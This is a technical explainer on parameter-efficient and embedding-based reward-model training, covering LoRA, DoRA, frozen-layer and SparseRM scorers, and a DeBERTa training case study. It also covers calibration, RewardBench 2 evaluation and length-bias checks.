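LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a small correction to it. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, form the correction by multiplying two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

A matrix with 768 rows and 768 columns contains 589,824 numbers. At a rank $r$ of 8, $B$ has 768 rows and 8 columns, and $A$ has 8 rows and 768 columns, so training changes 12,288 numbers, about 2% as many. $A$ computes eight weighted sums of the incoming vector, and $B$ turns those sums into a change in the outgoing vector. The constant $\alpha$ scales this change. $B$ starts at zero, so the network initially behaves exactly as it did before $A$ and $B$ were added.

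Training only part of the network saves a lot of memory. With rank-8 corrections to the four attention matrices in each layer, Llama 3.1 8B has 6.8 million trainable numbers. These take 0.1 gigabytes at 16 bytes each, and the frozen weights take 16 gigabytes at 2 bytes each. Activations for 16 pairs add about 4 gigabytes with full recomputation, so the run just fits on a 24-gigabyte gaming card. Small encoders don't need this saving, since DeBERTa-v3-base needs only 2.9 gigabytes even when every weight is trainable.

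LoRA saves much less computation. Full training takes 6 operations per parameter for each token, and LoRA skips only the 2 that compute how each frozen weight should change. It must still carry the error down through the layers, because the corrections in the lower layers need it. That leaves 4 operations, in line with a 2025 finding from Thinking Machines Lab, cited in Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, that a well-configured LoRA can match full training with about 67% of the compute. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues measured 43.1 tokens per second per card with LoRA and 32.5 with full training, so LoRA took 25% less time per token.

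After training, one can add $BA$ to $W_0$ once and run the reward model at its normal speed. Alternatively, one can keep the corrections separate, as a small file called an adapter, and let several adapters share one frozen network. A product could then have one scorer for helpfulness and another for safety without holding two large models in memory. Adapters also reduce the compute needed to train an ensemble of reward models, the subject of *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024).

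The scoring head starts from random weights, so it must be trained in full, and it must be saved with the adapter. Otherwise the software creates a new random head when it loads the model, and pairwise accuracy falls to about 50%. In TRL, Hugging Face's training library, users can prevent this by adding the head, named `score`, to the list of modules to save. The head of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has only 4,096 weights, so training it takes almost no extra compute.

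### LoRA compared with full training

The most direct test on reward models is Google's *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), which compares the same models trained with and without LoRA, with adapters attached only to the attention matrices. The table gives accuracies for PaLM 2 S, the largest of the paper's three text models. The first three tasks use preference pairs, and in the last, the model judges whether an action on a phone screen was correct.

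| Task | All weights | Rank 1 | Rank 4 | Rank 8 | Rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 76.6% | 76.0% | 78.7% | 79.1% | 75.0% |
| Helpfulness | 83.2% | 80.9% | 82.2% | 81.6% | 81.3% |
| Summaries | 78.7% | 77.2% | 79.7% | 77.3% | 77.0% |
| Phone actions | 93.1% | 90.8% | 91.2% | 92.0% | 92.2% |

Sidahmed and colleagues conclude that LoRA matches full training. Averaged over all ranks and tasks, its accuracy is 0.9 points lower, but this gap may be noise, because accuracy on harmlessness varies by 4 points between ranks with no clear pattern. On these tasks, LoRA used 43% to 56% as much memory as full training and trained 1.5 to 1.9 times as fast.

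LoRA may reduce accuracy more in small models. With the smallest PaLM 2 model, it was 0.9 to 2.4 points less accurate than full training on the three preference tasks, but more accurate on phone actions. Hu and colleagues found no such loss on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. RoBERTa-base averaged 87.2 with LoRA and 86.4 with full training, and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeBERTa averaged 91.3 with LoRA and 91.1 with full training. However, the full-training figures come from earlier publications, and LoRA's lead on RoBERTa-base comes entirely from one of the eight tests.

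Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that LoRA and full fine-tuning produce weight matrices with very different structures, even when the resulting models are equally accurate. Two reward models that do equally well on familiar pairs could therefore behave differently on unusual answers, such as those a policy produces late in training.

LoRA may limit the policy more than the reward model. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared policies trained against three different reward signals. The policies scored 0.296, 0.317 and 0.330 with full training, but all three scored 0.295 with rank-32 LoRA, apparently because the adapters could not learn any more at that training budget. A team that compares reward models by training small LoRA policies could wrongly conclude that the reward models are equally good.

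Actual runs take longer than the operation count suggests. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) trained rank-32 reward models on Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, and each experiment took about 24 hours on two A100s. Someone renting GPUs should budget for several times the theoretical minimum.

### DoRA

DoRA, or weight-decomposed low-rank adaptation, separates the size of a weight vector from its direction. A column of weights (3, 4), for example, has magnitude 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8). DoRA trains the magnitudes directly and uses a LoRA correction to change the directions:

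$$W = m \cdot \frac{W_0 + BA}{\lVert W_0 + BA \rVert}$$

The norm in the denominator is computed for each column, and $m$ contains one magnitude per column. DoRA can therefore change a column's magnitude and direction separately, while a correction in plain LoRA usually changes both. For the 768 by 768 matrix at rank 8, the magnitudes add 768 trainable numbers to LoRA's 12,288. Computing the norms makes training somewhat slower, but the result can be merged into one ordinary matrix afterward.

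Pan tried DoRA while searching for the best training settings for the ModernBERT specialists, but only the reasoning specialists ended up using it. Pan reports that it brought them significant gains over full training but gives no figures. The rank was 128, which is high for such small networks. At that rank, DoRA trains about a quarter as many numbers in a 1,024-by-1,024 matrix as full training would. Pan left a controlled comparison to future work, so there is little reason to choose DoRA over LoRA without testing both.

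### Freezing the lowest layers

Another option is to freeze the lowest layers and train the rest normally. This shortens the backward pass because backpropagation starts at the scoring head and can stop at the lowest trainable layer. The frozen layers below need only a forward pass, and their activations don't need to be stored. The token embedding table must also be frozen, because otherwise backpropagation would have to continue through the frozen layers to reach it.

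For the 8-billion-parameter decoder, the options compare roughly as follows, leaving out activations and the special treatment of the vocabulary table.

| Trainable part | Operations per parameter per token | Weights, gradients and Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Every weight | 6 | 128 GB |
| LoRA in every layer | 4 | 16 GB |
| All weights in the upper half | 4 | 72 GB |
| LoRA in the upper half | 3 | 16 GB |
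| Scoring head only | 2 | 16 GB |

Pan froze layers for a different reason, to preserve the general knowledge of language that the lower layers acquired in pretraining. The best number to freeze varied widely. The large chat specialist had 26 of its 28 layers frozen, while the base-sized one had only 2 of 22. For reasoning, the large model had 12 frozen and the base model had 17. These numbers came from a search that also varied the learning rate and the wording of the instruction, so they don't support any general rule.

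### A small scorer on stored embeddings

If the whole network is frozen, the same text always produces the same embedding. Developers can therefore run each answer through the network once, store the embeddings, and train any number of small scorers on them. An embedding of 2,048 numbers takes 8 kilobytes, so the embeddings for 20,000 answers fit in 164 megabytes.

With a simple scoring head $w$, the difference between two scores is

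$$r_A - r_B = w \cdot (\phi_A - \phi_B)$$

where $\phi_A$ and $\phi_B$ are the embeddings of the two answers. Minimising the Bradley–Terry loss is then ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the embeddings, which any statistics package can do in seconds.

Boosted trees are another choice. They add up many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. Standard tree software expects one label per row, but a preference label applies to a pair of answers. In their paper on the Bradley–Terry model, Sun and colleagues split each pair into two rows, labeling the preferred answer 1 and the rejected one 0. The trees learn to predict each answer's label, and the log-odds of that prediction serve as the score.

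In *Reusing Embeddings*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) timed both kinds of scorer against reward models that process the text itself. The times cover training on 10,000 samples and evaluation on 4,000. The V100 is an older data-centre card.

| Reward model | Processor only | V100 |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees on embeddings | 8 seconds | – |
| Small network on embeddings | 28 seconds | 33 seconds |
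| GPT-2 | over 2 hours | 879 seconds |
| Gemma 2B with rank-8 LoRA | – | 4,755 seconds |

The small network has three layers and about 590,000 weights, and it ran slightly faster without the graphics card.

The short times don't include computing the embeddings. Embedding a text takes half as many operations as LoRA training on it, so embedding all 14,000 samples with Gemma 2B should take a little over half as long as the LoRA run, or about 45 minutes on the V100. The first scorer therefore saves less than half the time, but later scorers can reuse the embeddings and save nearly all of it. Embeddings are most useful for experiments that need many scorers, such as comparing sets of labels or choosing which pairs to label next.

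### Where embedding scorers win and lose

Sun and colleagues compared accuracy as well as speed. They took 40,000 prompts each from the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of HH-RLHF and had three language models, Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, write ten answers to each. An existing reward model, rather than people, labeled random pairs of these answers. Such a stand-in for true preferences is called a gold reward model and lets researchers control label quality. They added errors to about 5%, 30%, 40% or 45% of the labels, with more errors on pairs that were close in quality, and trained reward models on 500 to 10,000 pairs. The embeddings always came from Gemma 2B.

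The embedding scorers beat GPT-2 in every condition, and their results varied less between runs. Against Gemma 2B with LoRA, the outcome depended on the data:

- With few pairs or very noisy labels, the embedding scorers did as well or better.
- On harmlessness, they matched the LoRA model throughout.
- On helpfulness, the LoRA model pulled ahead as labels became more plentiful and more accurate.

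A likely explanation is that a network with billions of weights can fit the errors in a small, noisy dataset, while a small scorer trained on fixed embeddings has less capacity to do so. With enough good labels, the LoRA model can learn features that the original embedding lacks. Harmfulness is probably easy to predict from a general embedding, while helpfulness may depend on finer details.

The error rate of human labels probably falls between the 5% and 30% conditions. InstructGPT's labelers, for example, had an implied error rate of 16%. LoRA is therefore likely to be worth using for a team with several thousand human comparisons about general helpfulness. Simulated errors are also less harmful than real ones because they do not include biases that labelers share, such as a preference for long answers.

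Theory gives little help in predicting how many pairs are enough. In their earlier paper, Sun and colleagues prove that a network on embeddings recovers the true differences in score as the number of pairs $n$ grows. Apart from logarithmic factors, the guaranteed error shrinks like

$$n^{-s/(s+d)}$$

where $s$ reflects how smooth the true score is and $d$ is the length of the embedding. With $s$ = 2 and $d$ = 2,048, ten times as many pairs would reduce the bound by only 0.2%. The scorers clearly learn much faster than that in practice. The proof also assumes that the true score depends only on the embedding, which is the assumption that seems to fail for helpfulness.

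### The cost of testing best-of-500

Embeddings also reduce the compute needed for large tests. Sun and colleagues measured the quality of the answer a scorer picked as the best of 500. They used three language models and two datasets, with 2,000 test prompts for each pairing, so they had 12,000 prompts and 6 million answers to score. They estimate that a 2-billion-parameter reward model would need more than 100 hours on V100 cards to score them, and a second reward model would need as long again.

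With stored embeddings, scoring the million answers from one language model on one dataset usually takes less than a minute. Training and testing 12,000 scorers took under a day on a server with 128 processor cores and no graphics card. Half were boosted trees, which took 4.9 hours in total, and half were small networks, which took 17.3 hours. The 6 million embeddings still have to be computed once, which with Gemma 2B should take about as long as one round of scoring with a reward model of that size.

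A live best-of-N service gains less, since every new answer needs a new embedding. Sun and colleagues point out that a language model already computes embeddings as it writes, so a scorer that reads them adds almost no computation. This works only if the scorer was trained on embeddings from the same model and the service can access them. Policy training is harder because the policy's embeddings change as its weights do. A separate frozen network keeps the embeddings consistent but has to process every answer.

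### Frozen networks as judges

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a linear head on a frozen Qwen3-1.7B to predict whether an answer meets a written criterion. The reward during reinforcement learning is the weighted sum of these predictions over six to eleven criteria per question. The head learned from GPT-4o's yes-or-no labels, so this work tests frozen networks in general but provides little evidence about training on preference pairs.

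The frozen network's internal vectors contained far more information than its written verdicts showed. On science questions, the 1.7-billion-parameter model had a macro-F1 score of 0.443 when it wrote its verdicts and 0.835 when the linear head produced them from the internal vectors. (Macro-F1 combines precision and recall and gives "yes" and "no" verdicts equal weight.) An 8-billion-parameter model that wrote its verdicts scored only 0.609.

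The head needed few labels. It scored 0.767 after training on 50 questions, 0.805 after 100 and 0.834 after 1,000. For the reinforcement learning run, Xie and colleagues trained it on 500 answers, whose labels cost $2.43. Training against the head raised the policy's score from 0.232 to 0.643, compared with 0.594 for a policy trained against the 8-billion-parameter model's written verdicts. Judging took 2.3 hours instead of 25, but the whole run was only about a fifth shorter because most of the time went to other work.

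The evidence that a head outperforms the larger judge is weaker than the evidence that it saves time. Policies trained with heads on the 0.6-, 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 scored between 0.506 and 0.588, all below the 0.594 achieved with written verdicts.

Xie and colleagues also fine-tuned the whole network to write correct verdicts and then trained a new head on it. On the science questions, the fine-tuning changed the head's score by less than 0.01 at every model size. Training the network and head together might have worked better, but they did not try it.

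A head trained on a frozen network still does worse on unfamiliar text. The same head's score fell from 0.835 to 0.741 when the answers came from two other language models. A head trained on science criteria scored 0.718 on medical ones, compared with 0.782 for a head trained on medicine. One remedy is to keep updating only the head on fresh data during policy training, as in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026).

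### Which vectors to use

The choice of input vector can matter more than the choice of head. Xie and colleagues' linear head scored 0.834 with the last token's vector and 0.761 with the average of all tokens' vectors. Replacing it with a small network added at most 0.006.

A reward head often works better on an earlier layer than on the last one, perhaps because the last layer of a decoder mainly serves to predict the next token. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), which covers models that also process images, a linear head on an earlier layer beat one on the last layer at every model size and on all three benchmarks. Trying several layers takes little extra compute, since one forward pass produces the vectors for all of them.

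In the same work, one head had learned to tell human writing from a model's writing. On a benchmark where models had written both answers, it tended to prefer the wrong one. If the preferred answers in a dataset come from people and the rejected ones from a model, a head can reach high test accuracy by telling the two sources apart, without learning anything about quality.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, use every layer and every token. Their scorer, SWIFT, joins the vectors from all layers for each token and computes two weighted sums from them, a score $r_t$ and an importance $g_t$ between 0 and 1. The answer's score is the weighted average

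$$R = \frac{\sum_t g_t\, r_t}{\sum_t g_t}$$

For Llama 3.1 8B, SWIFT has about 270,000 trainable parameters. Guo and colleagues trained it on 6,000 problems per dataset, with eight solutions to each, labeled only as correct or incorrect. On competition mathematics, Llama solved 47.2% of problems with one attempt. Using SWIFT to pick the best of 16 attempts raised this to 59.4%, compared with 52.4% for an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model from 2024 and 53.0% for a 7-billion-parameter reward model fine-tuned on the same solutions.

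Unlike the other scorers, SWIFT reads the vectors the model computed while solving the problem, which partly reflect how likely the answer is to be right. This advantage may not carry over to matters of taste, which Guo and colleagues did not test. Storing the vectors is also impractical. One 512-token answer produces 138 megabytes of them in 16-bit numbers, so storing those for the 48,000 training solutions at that length would take 6.6 terabytes. A project would have to use fewer layers or process the vectors as the model produces them.

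### SparseRM

People can rarely interpret the individual numbers in an embedding. *SparseRM* (Liu, Li et al., 2025) scores an answer from a few hundred directions in the embedding, many of which have a recognisable meaning. It finds these directions with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Free autoencoders exist for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, so users of those models do not need to train their own.

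SparseRM is built in four steps:

1. Run preferred and rejected answers through the frozen model and take the last token's vector from a chosen layer.
2. Count how often each dictionary direction is active in the two groups. A direction active in 30% of preferred answers and 10% of rejected ones gets a difference of 0.2.
3. Keep the 128 directions that most favour preferred answers and the 128 that most favour rejected ones.
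4. Multiply each answer's vector by these 256 directions, and train a small network on the resulting 256 numbers.

The small network has 512 hidden units and about 132,000 trainable parameters, less than 1% of the number trained in the LoRA reward models in the comparison. Its loss is $\max(0, \gamma - (r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}}))$, which is zero once the preferred response scores higher than the rejected one by at least the margin $\gamma$.

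Liu and colleagues trained on about 1,000 pairs per dataset. The table shows pairwise accuracy for SparseRM and three variants that differ in the small network's input, all with Gemma 2 9B as the frozen model.

| Input to the small network | Safety | Red-teaming | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 256 selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
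| How strongly each dictionary entry is active | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |
| The full vector | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

Most of the accuracy comes from the frozen model. Replacing the selected directions with random ones lowers accuracy by only 1 to 3 points, and the full vector, which needs no autoencoder, does as well as the selected directions. Accuracy is also high partly because the tasks mostly contrast safe answers with unsafe ones or true answers with false ones. These results don't show how SparseRM would handle two acceptable answers that differ in helpfulness.

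Liu and colleagues argue that the selected directions generalize better to new text. They had the policy write pairs of good and bad answers, used each scorer to discard pairs that seemed in the wrong order, and trained the policy with DPO on the rest. Policies trained on pairs filtered with SparseRM scored 79.9, 60.4 and 65.2 on the three tasks, compared with 78.7, 59.5 and 64.9 for the full vector. With roughly a thousand test items per task, gaps of 0.3 to 1.2 points could easily be chance. The benefit of filtering was clearer with Gemma 2 2B, where filtering with SparseRM raised the safety score from 73.4 to 79.5, about the same as the best LoRA-trained reward model's 79.4.

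A reward model with few trainable weights can still need a lot of computation to score an answer. SparseRM with Gemma 2 9B uses the output of the 31st of 42 layers, so scoring each answer takes about three-quarters of a full forward pass. ModernBERT-large, with all its weights trained, would take less than a tenth of that computation.

The better reason to use SparseRM is that a person can inspect its inputs. Four of the ten leading directions for truthfulness had labels related to judging statements, such as "Negation or disagreement" and "WRONG, untrue remarks". If a direction tracked bullet points or length, the team could remove it and retrain in seconds. The small network can still combine directions in ways that are hard to follow, and a weighted sum of the 256 numbers would be easier to check.

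For a team with only a few hundred preference pairs, logistic regression on the embeddings of an instruction-tuned decoder is a good baseline. It trains in minutes, and a LoRA run that can't beat it on held-out pairs isn't worth keeping. The team should repeat the comparison as it collects more labels, since LoRA is more likely to keep improving.

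## A training run on one graphics card and how to test the result

This section follows the small reward model from the earlier cost estimates because its developer published the failed runs along with the successful one. The developer trained DeBERTa-v3-base, an encoder with 184 million parameters, on 60,700 UltraFeedback pairs using one RTX 3090. The account comes from one person's model page, *DeBERTa-v3 Preference Reward Model*, so its settings need checking against other sources. Some of them differ a good deal from the defaults in TRL.

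### Preparing the pairs

Training libraries use nearly the same format for preference pairs. NVIDIA's *Reward Model Training in NeMo RL* describes software that accepts exactly two answers per entry, so a ranking has to be split into pairs first. TRL's example code removes ties before training.

The developer gave the encoder each prompt and answer as two segments with a separator between them. Any later scoring has to use the same format. The standard RewardBench 2 software would have joined the prompt and answer without the separator, so the developer added a template that reproduced the training format. Decoders have the same problem with the markers that separate turns in a conversation.

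The code kept only the first 512 tokens of each prompt and answer combined. If the prompt alone fills that limit, both answers are cut off entirely and the two texts are identical. The model learns nothing from such a pair, because the two scores are equal whatever the weights are. The developer's code dropped these pairs and found only one among the 62,688 in the training and test sets.

That count understates the harm from truncation. In 39% of the test pairs, at least one text exceeded the limit. The AI judge that labeled UltraFeedback had received those answers in full, while the encoder received only the beginning. If an answer lost because of a mistake in its last paragraph, the encoder was trained on the label without the passage that explained it.

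TRL instead discards any pair in which either text is too long, with a default limit of 1,024 tokens. A limit of 512 would remove about 24,000 of the 60,700 training pairs, if the training pairs resemble the test pairs. Losing them would lower accuracy by about 1.7 points, by the earlier rule of thumb of 2.4 points per doubling of the data. It would also leave the model with no long answers to learn from. Counting the tokens in a dataset takes a few minutes and should come before choosing either the limit or the network.

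### The settings and two failed runs

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. The developer raised it from zero to 2 × 10⁻⁵ over the first 6% of the updates. This warm-up protects the pretrained weights while the scoring head is still random. One pass over the data took about 1.7 hours, more than 20 times the 4 minutes estimated from the operation count for an A100 at full speed.

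At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, the model ranked 51.0% of the test pairs correctly, which is within the margin of error of guessing. A failure like this usually shows early in training, because the difference between the scores for the two responses in a pair stays near zero and the loss stays near 0.69, the value for a 50/50 guess. TRL logs both every ten updates by default, so anyone watching can stop the run within minutes.

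TRL's default learning rate is 10⁻⁴, twice the rate at which DeBERTa failed. Malik and colleagues tried lower rates for their 8-billion-parameter decoders. They compared 10⁻⁶, 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 2 × 10⁻⁵ on the same data, and 3 × 10⁻⁶ did best. A library default is therefore a poor guide when every weight is trainable, and short runs at three or four rates on a few thousand pairs are safer. For LoRA, TRL suggests a rate of about 10⁻³. The exact rate at which DeBERTa fails probably also depends on the batch size, which the developer's page does not give.

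The other failure was a run with a limit of 1,024 tokens. It crashed with a memory-access error after 8.5 hours, before it had saved a checkpoint (a copy of the weights from which training can resume), so the developer lost the whole run. A full pass would have taken 9 to 12 hours, five to seven times as long as at 512 tokens. Doubling the token limit can't explain that much extra time on its own, so the card was probably also running short of memory. Saving a checkpoint every half hour would have limited the loss to about half an hour of training.

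TRL has two more settings worth copying. It turns off dropout, which makes the scores less consistent by randomly setting some of the network's internal numbers to zero during training. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't constrain the average score, so TRL also offers a small penalty, with a recommended weight of 0.01, that pulls the average toward zero.

### One pass or two

Lambert says reward models are usually trained for a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting. Malik and colleagues tested this and found that a single pass is sometimes the wrong choice. The table shows average RewardBench 2 scores for five combinations of model, data and learning rate.

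| Starting model and data | Learning rate | One pass | Two passes | Three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, Tulu pairs | 10⁻⁶ | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B, Tulu pairs | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B, Tulu pairs | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B, Skywork pairs | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Tulu pairs | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

A second pass helped in four of the five cases, and a third never improved on the second. At the highest learning rate, each additional pass made the model worse. Elsewhere in the same work, two pairs of runs with identical listed settings differed by 0.9 and 1.0 points, so only the gains of 2.9 and 3.5 points clearly exceed the variation between runs.

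None of these runs used an encoder, and the DeBERTa developer made only one pass. A second would have taken another 1.7 hours. The sensible approach is to save a checkpoint after the first pass, train for a second, and keep whichever checkpoint does better on held-out pairs.

### Accuracy on held-out pairs

The finished model ranked 70.3% of 1,987 held-out UltraFeedback pairs correctly. For an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ pairs, the 95% margin of error is about

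$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which here is 2.0 percentage points, so the true figure probably lies between 68% and 72%. With 100 pairs, the margin would be 9 points.

Testing two models on the same pairs gives a more precise comparison than using separate test sets, because pairs that both models get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference in their accuracy. Suppose that among 500 pairs, only model A is right on 60 and only model B is right on 40. Model A leads by 4 percentage points, with a margin of error of 3.9 points. Treating the two accuracies as coming from separate test sets would give a margin of about 5.7 points.

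The developer also ran OpenAssistant's DeBERTa-v3-large, which has 2.4 times as many parameters, on the same test. It scored 60.1%, 10 points below the smaller model. The smaller model had an advantage because its training and test pairs both came from UltraFeedback, while OpenAssistant's model was trained on other datasets. The developer acknowledges this on their page and doesn't present the smaller model as better.

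### Calibration

Some uses of a reward model require a measure of its confidence as well as a ranking of the answers. The Bradley–Terry formula turns every score difference into a probability, but that probability may be wrong on new pairs. If a model is calibrated, the answers it gives an 80% chance of winning win 80% of the time.

A common correction divides the difference by a constant $T$, called the temperature:

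$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{T}\right)$$

A temperature above 1 makes the model less confident, and one below 1 makes it more confident. The developer kept the weights fixed and searched for the temperature $T$ that gave the lowest Bradley–Terry loss on the held-out pairs. The result was 1.167, so the model had been slightly overconfident.

In the developer's example, the question is what causes the seasons. Answer A explains the tilt of the Earth's axis and scores −1.09. Answer B claims that the Earth moves closer to the Sun in summer and scores −2.31. The difference is 1.22, and dividing it by 1.167 gives 1.05. The probability that A is preferred is then σ(1.05) = 0.74, compared with 0.77 without the correction. A's score is negative even though A is a good answer, because the zero point is arbitrary.

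Dividing by $T$ never changes which answer scores higher, so pairwise accuracy stays the same. It also doesn't turn a single score into the probability that an answer is good. For example, σ(−1.09/1.167) is 0.28, but this doesn't mean answer A has a 28% chance of being good. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* notes that uses such as blocking unsafe answers need a further calibration step. That step could be fitting a small model to individual answers that people have marked acceptable or not.

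One number sums up how far the probabilities are off. The expected calibration error sorts pairs into $B$ bins by predicted probability and compares each bin's average prediction with what happened:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{observed}_b - \text{predicted}_b\bigr|$$

Suppose a reward model gives its favoured answer a 90% chance of being preferred in each of 1,000 pairs, and annotators prefer that answer in 800 of them. In another 1,000 pairs it gives its favoured answer a 60% chance, and annotators prefer that answer in 600. The gaps between predicted and actual rates are 0.10 and 0, and each group has half the pairs, so the expected calibration error is 0.05.

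Calibration error is easy to miscalculate on preference data because datasets usually list the preferred answer first. "The first answer wins" would then be true for every pair, and even a perfectly calibrated model would appear badly underconfident. *RewardUQ* (2026) avoids this by entering each pair in both orders with opposite labels. The seasons example would count once as 0.74 for A and once as 0.26 for B. It is also best to measure calibration error on pairs that were not used to fit $T$.

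Using a single temperature assumes that the model is equally overconfident everywhere. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) describes a model that learns a separate temperature for each group of labelers with different values. A simpler version would fit a temperature for each type of prompt, if each type has a few hundred test pairs.

The temperature is also specific to the settings under which it was fitted. The developer later found that the live service read up to 1,024 tokens while using a temperature fitted at 512. The mistake had little effect. At 1,024 tokens, accuracy was 70.5%, a difference of four pairs from the result at 512, and the best temperature was 1.14. The developer now stores the length limit in the same file as the temperature so that the two stay matched.

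### What a held-out test cannot detect

A model can pass both tests and still have learned the wrong thing. In a toy example, *reward-model-from-scratch*, the developer narinzar made 1,447 artificial pairs in which the longer and more polite answer always won. A small encoder trained on 1,158 of them ranked all 289 others correctly, with a calibration error of only 0.008. No test on pairs labeled by the same rule could have revealed that the model had learned nothing about whether an answer was true.

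Testing on held-out UltraFeedback pairs also can't reveal the AI judge's bias toward elaborate answers, because their labels contain the same bias. Detecting it requires data labeled by another source, or pairs built to test for it.

### How RewardBench 2 was built

RewardBench 2 is the most convenient outside test for general use. Malik and colleagues started from about 3,000 prompts and kept 1,865 after filtering and manual checks. About 70% are unpublished questions that people had put to chatbots. The team checked the prompts for overlap with 20 common evaluations. The answers come from 20 language models, and people wrote some. In five of the six domains, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones.

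- Factuality (475 prompts) tests whether a scorer notices false statements. Some wrong answers contain natural mistakes, and others come from models told to make subtle errors. The team kept a prompt only if two language models agreed about which answers were accurate, which removed around 30%.
- Precise instruction following (160) adds an exact constraint to a request. All four answers come from the same language model, so that they differ mainly in whether they obey it.
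- Mathematics (183) ranges from school geometry to university calculus. The team took the most common answer among strong models as a provisional key before its check by hand.
- Safety (450) tests whether a scorer recognises when a model should refuse or comply. The team left out topics on which reasonable people disagree about what a model should do.
- Focus (495) tests whether an answer is on topic. A language model changed each prompt slightly, and the wrong answers respond to the changed versions.
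- Ties (102) has questions with many right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow.

A scorer does well on the ties test if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. Suppose "red" scores 2.0, "green" 1.7 and the wrong answer "pink" 0.3. The right answers are 0.3 apart, and the lower of them is 1.4 above "pink", so the scorer meets both conditions. If "red" scored 4.0 instead, the order would still be correct, but the gap of 2.3 between "red" and "green" would exceed the 1.4 between "green" and "pink". A policy trained on such scores would gain more reward from always answering "red" than from avoiding wrong answers.

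The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so one Ties question counts almost five times as much as one Focus question. Random guessing scores far below 25% on Ties.

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, used the same data to measure calibration. They extended the Bradley–Terry formula to four answers by dividing each $e^{r}$ by the sum of all four. For example, scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 give the first answer a 61% chance of being the best. Reward models with better calibration tended to have higher benchmark scores. This relationship was weakest in mathematics and precise instructions, perhaps because a small slip there makes an otherwise good answer wrong.

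### The same model on three tests

The DeBERTa model that reached 70.3% on UltraFeedback scored 25.3 on RewardBench 2. The table compares it with OpenAssistant's larger encoder and with the strongest scorer Malik and colleagues list.

| Domain | UltraFeedback DeBERTa, 184 million | OpenAssistant DeBERTa, 435 million | Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 28.8 | 38.5 | 84.6 |
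| Precise instructions | 23.1 | 26.9 | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 47.1 | 50.3 | 77.6 |
| Safety | 35.8 | 36.7 | 96.7 |
| Focus | 15.8 | 27.7 | 98.4 |
| Ties | 1.4 | 12.0 | 81.2 |
| Average | 25.3 | 32.0 | 84.1 |

The small encoder led the larger one by 10 points on UltraFeedback but trails it by 7 here. The small encoder is therefore the better choice for ranking answers like those in UltraFeedback and the larger one for general use, but someone who looked at only one of the tests would choose the same model for both.

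The small model's average matches the 25% expected from random guessing, but its scores in mathematics and safety are clearly higher. On focus, it got about 78 of 495 prompts right, while guessing would get about 124. That shortfall is too large to be chance, so the model was systematically scoring off-topic answers above the one that addressed the question.

Length may be part of the reason. In a section of the first RewardBench that used a similar method, texts with off-topic answers averaged 173 tokens and those with on-topic answers averaged 70. But length can't explain everything, because the model did better than guessing on safety, where the right answer is often a short refusal.

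The third test compared the reward model's choices with those of one human rater. In 15 blind comparisons between answers from Llama 3.2 and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, the model agreed with the rater 6 times. The 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate runs from about 16% to 68%. The model could be much worse than guessing or right two times out of three, so the result supports no conclusion. A test would need roughly 200 votes to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a model with 60% accuracy from guessing. At the labelling prices given earlier, these would cost $60 to $134.

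A project without labelers can use public human votes. Frick, Li and colleagues offer 16,038 pairs from Chatbot Arena, in over 121 languages, in *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*. Malik and colleagues tested 14 reward models whose RewardBench 2 scores ran from about 50 to 73, and all agreed with the human votes on 59.5% to 63.5% of pairs. A result of 62% is normal for a decent reward model, and the test hardly separates decent models from very good ones.

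Public test sets also become less reliable when their contents leak into training data. RewardBench's maintainers have frozen the first version's leaderboard and warn that many of its top models had trained on contaminated data. A private test set avoids this problem. NVIDIA's software can evaluate a model on several test sets during one training run, so a project can compare results on familiar pairs, outside pairs and its own private pairs.

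### Probes for length bias

The quickest check for length bias is to score several answers to each prompt and count how often the longest one gets the highest score. This requires no labels. *PIKA* (2025) reports that the longest answer scored highest 30.8% of the time across 5,000 prompts with five answers each. If length were unrelated to the score, this would happen about 20% of the time.

The correlation between length and score is another simple measure, but it should be calculated separately within each prompt because offsets between prompts can distort a correlation over the whole dataset.

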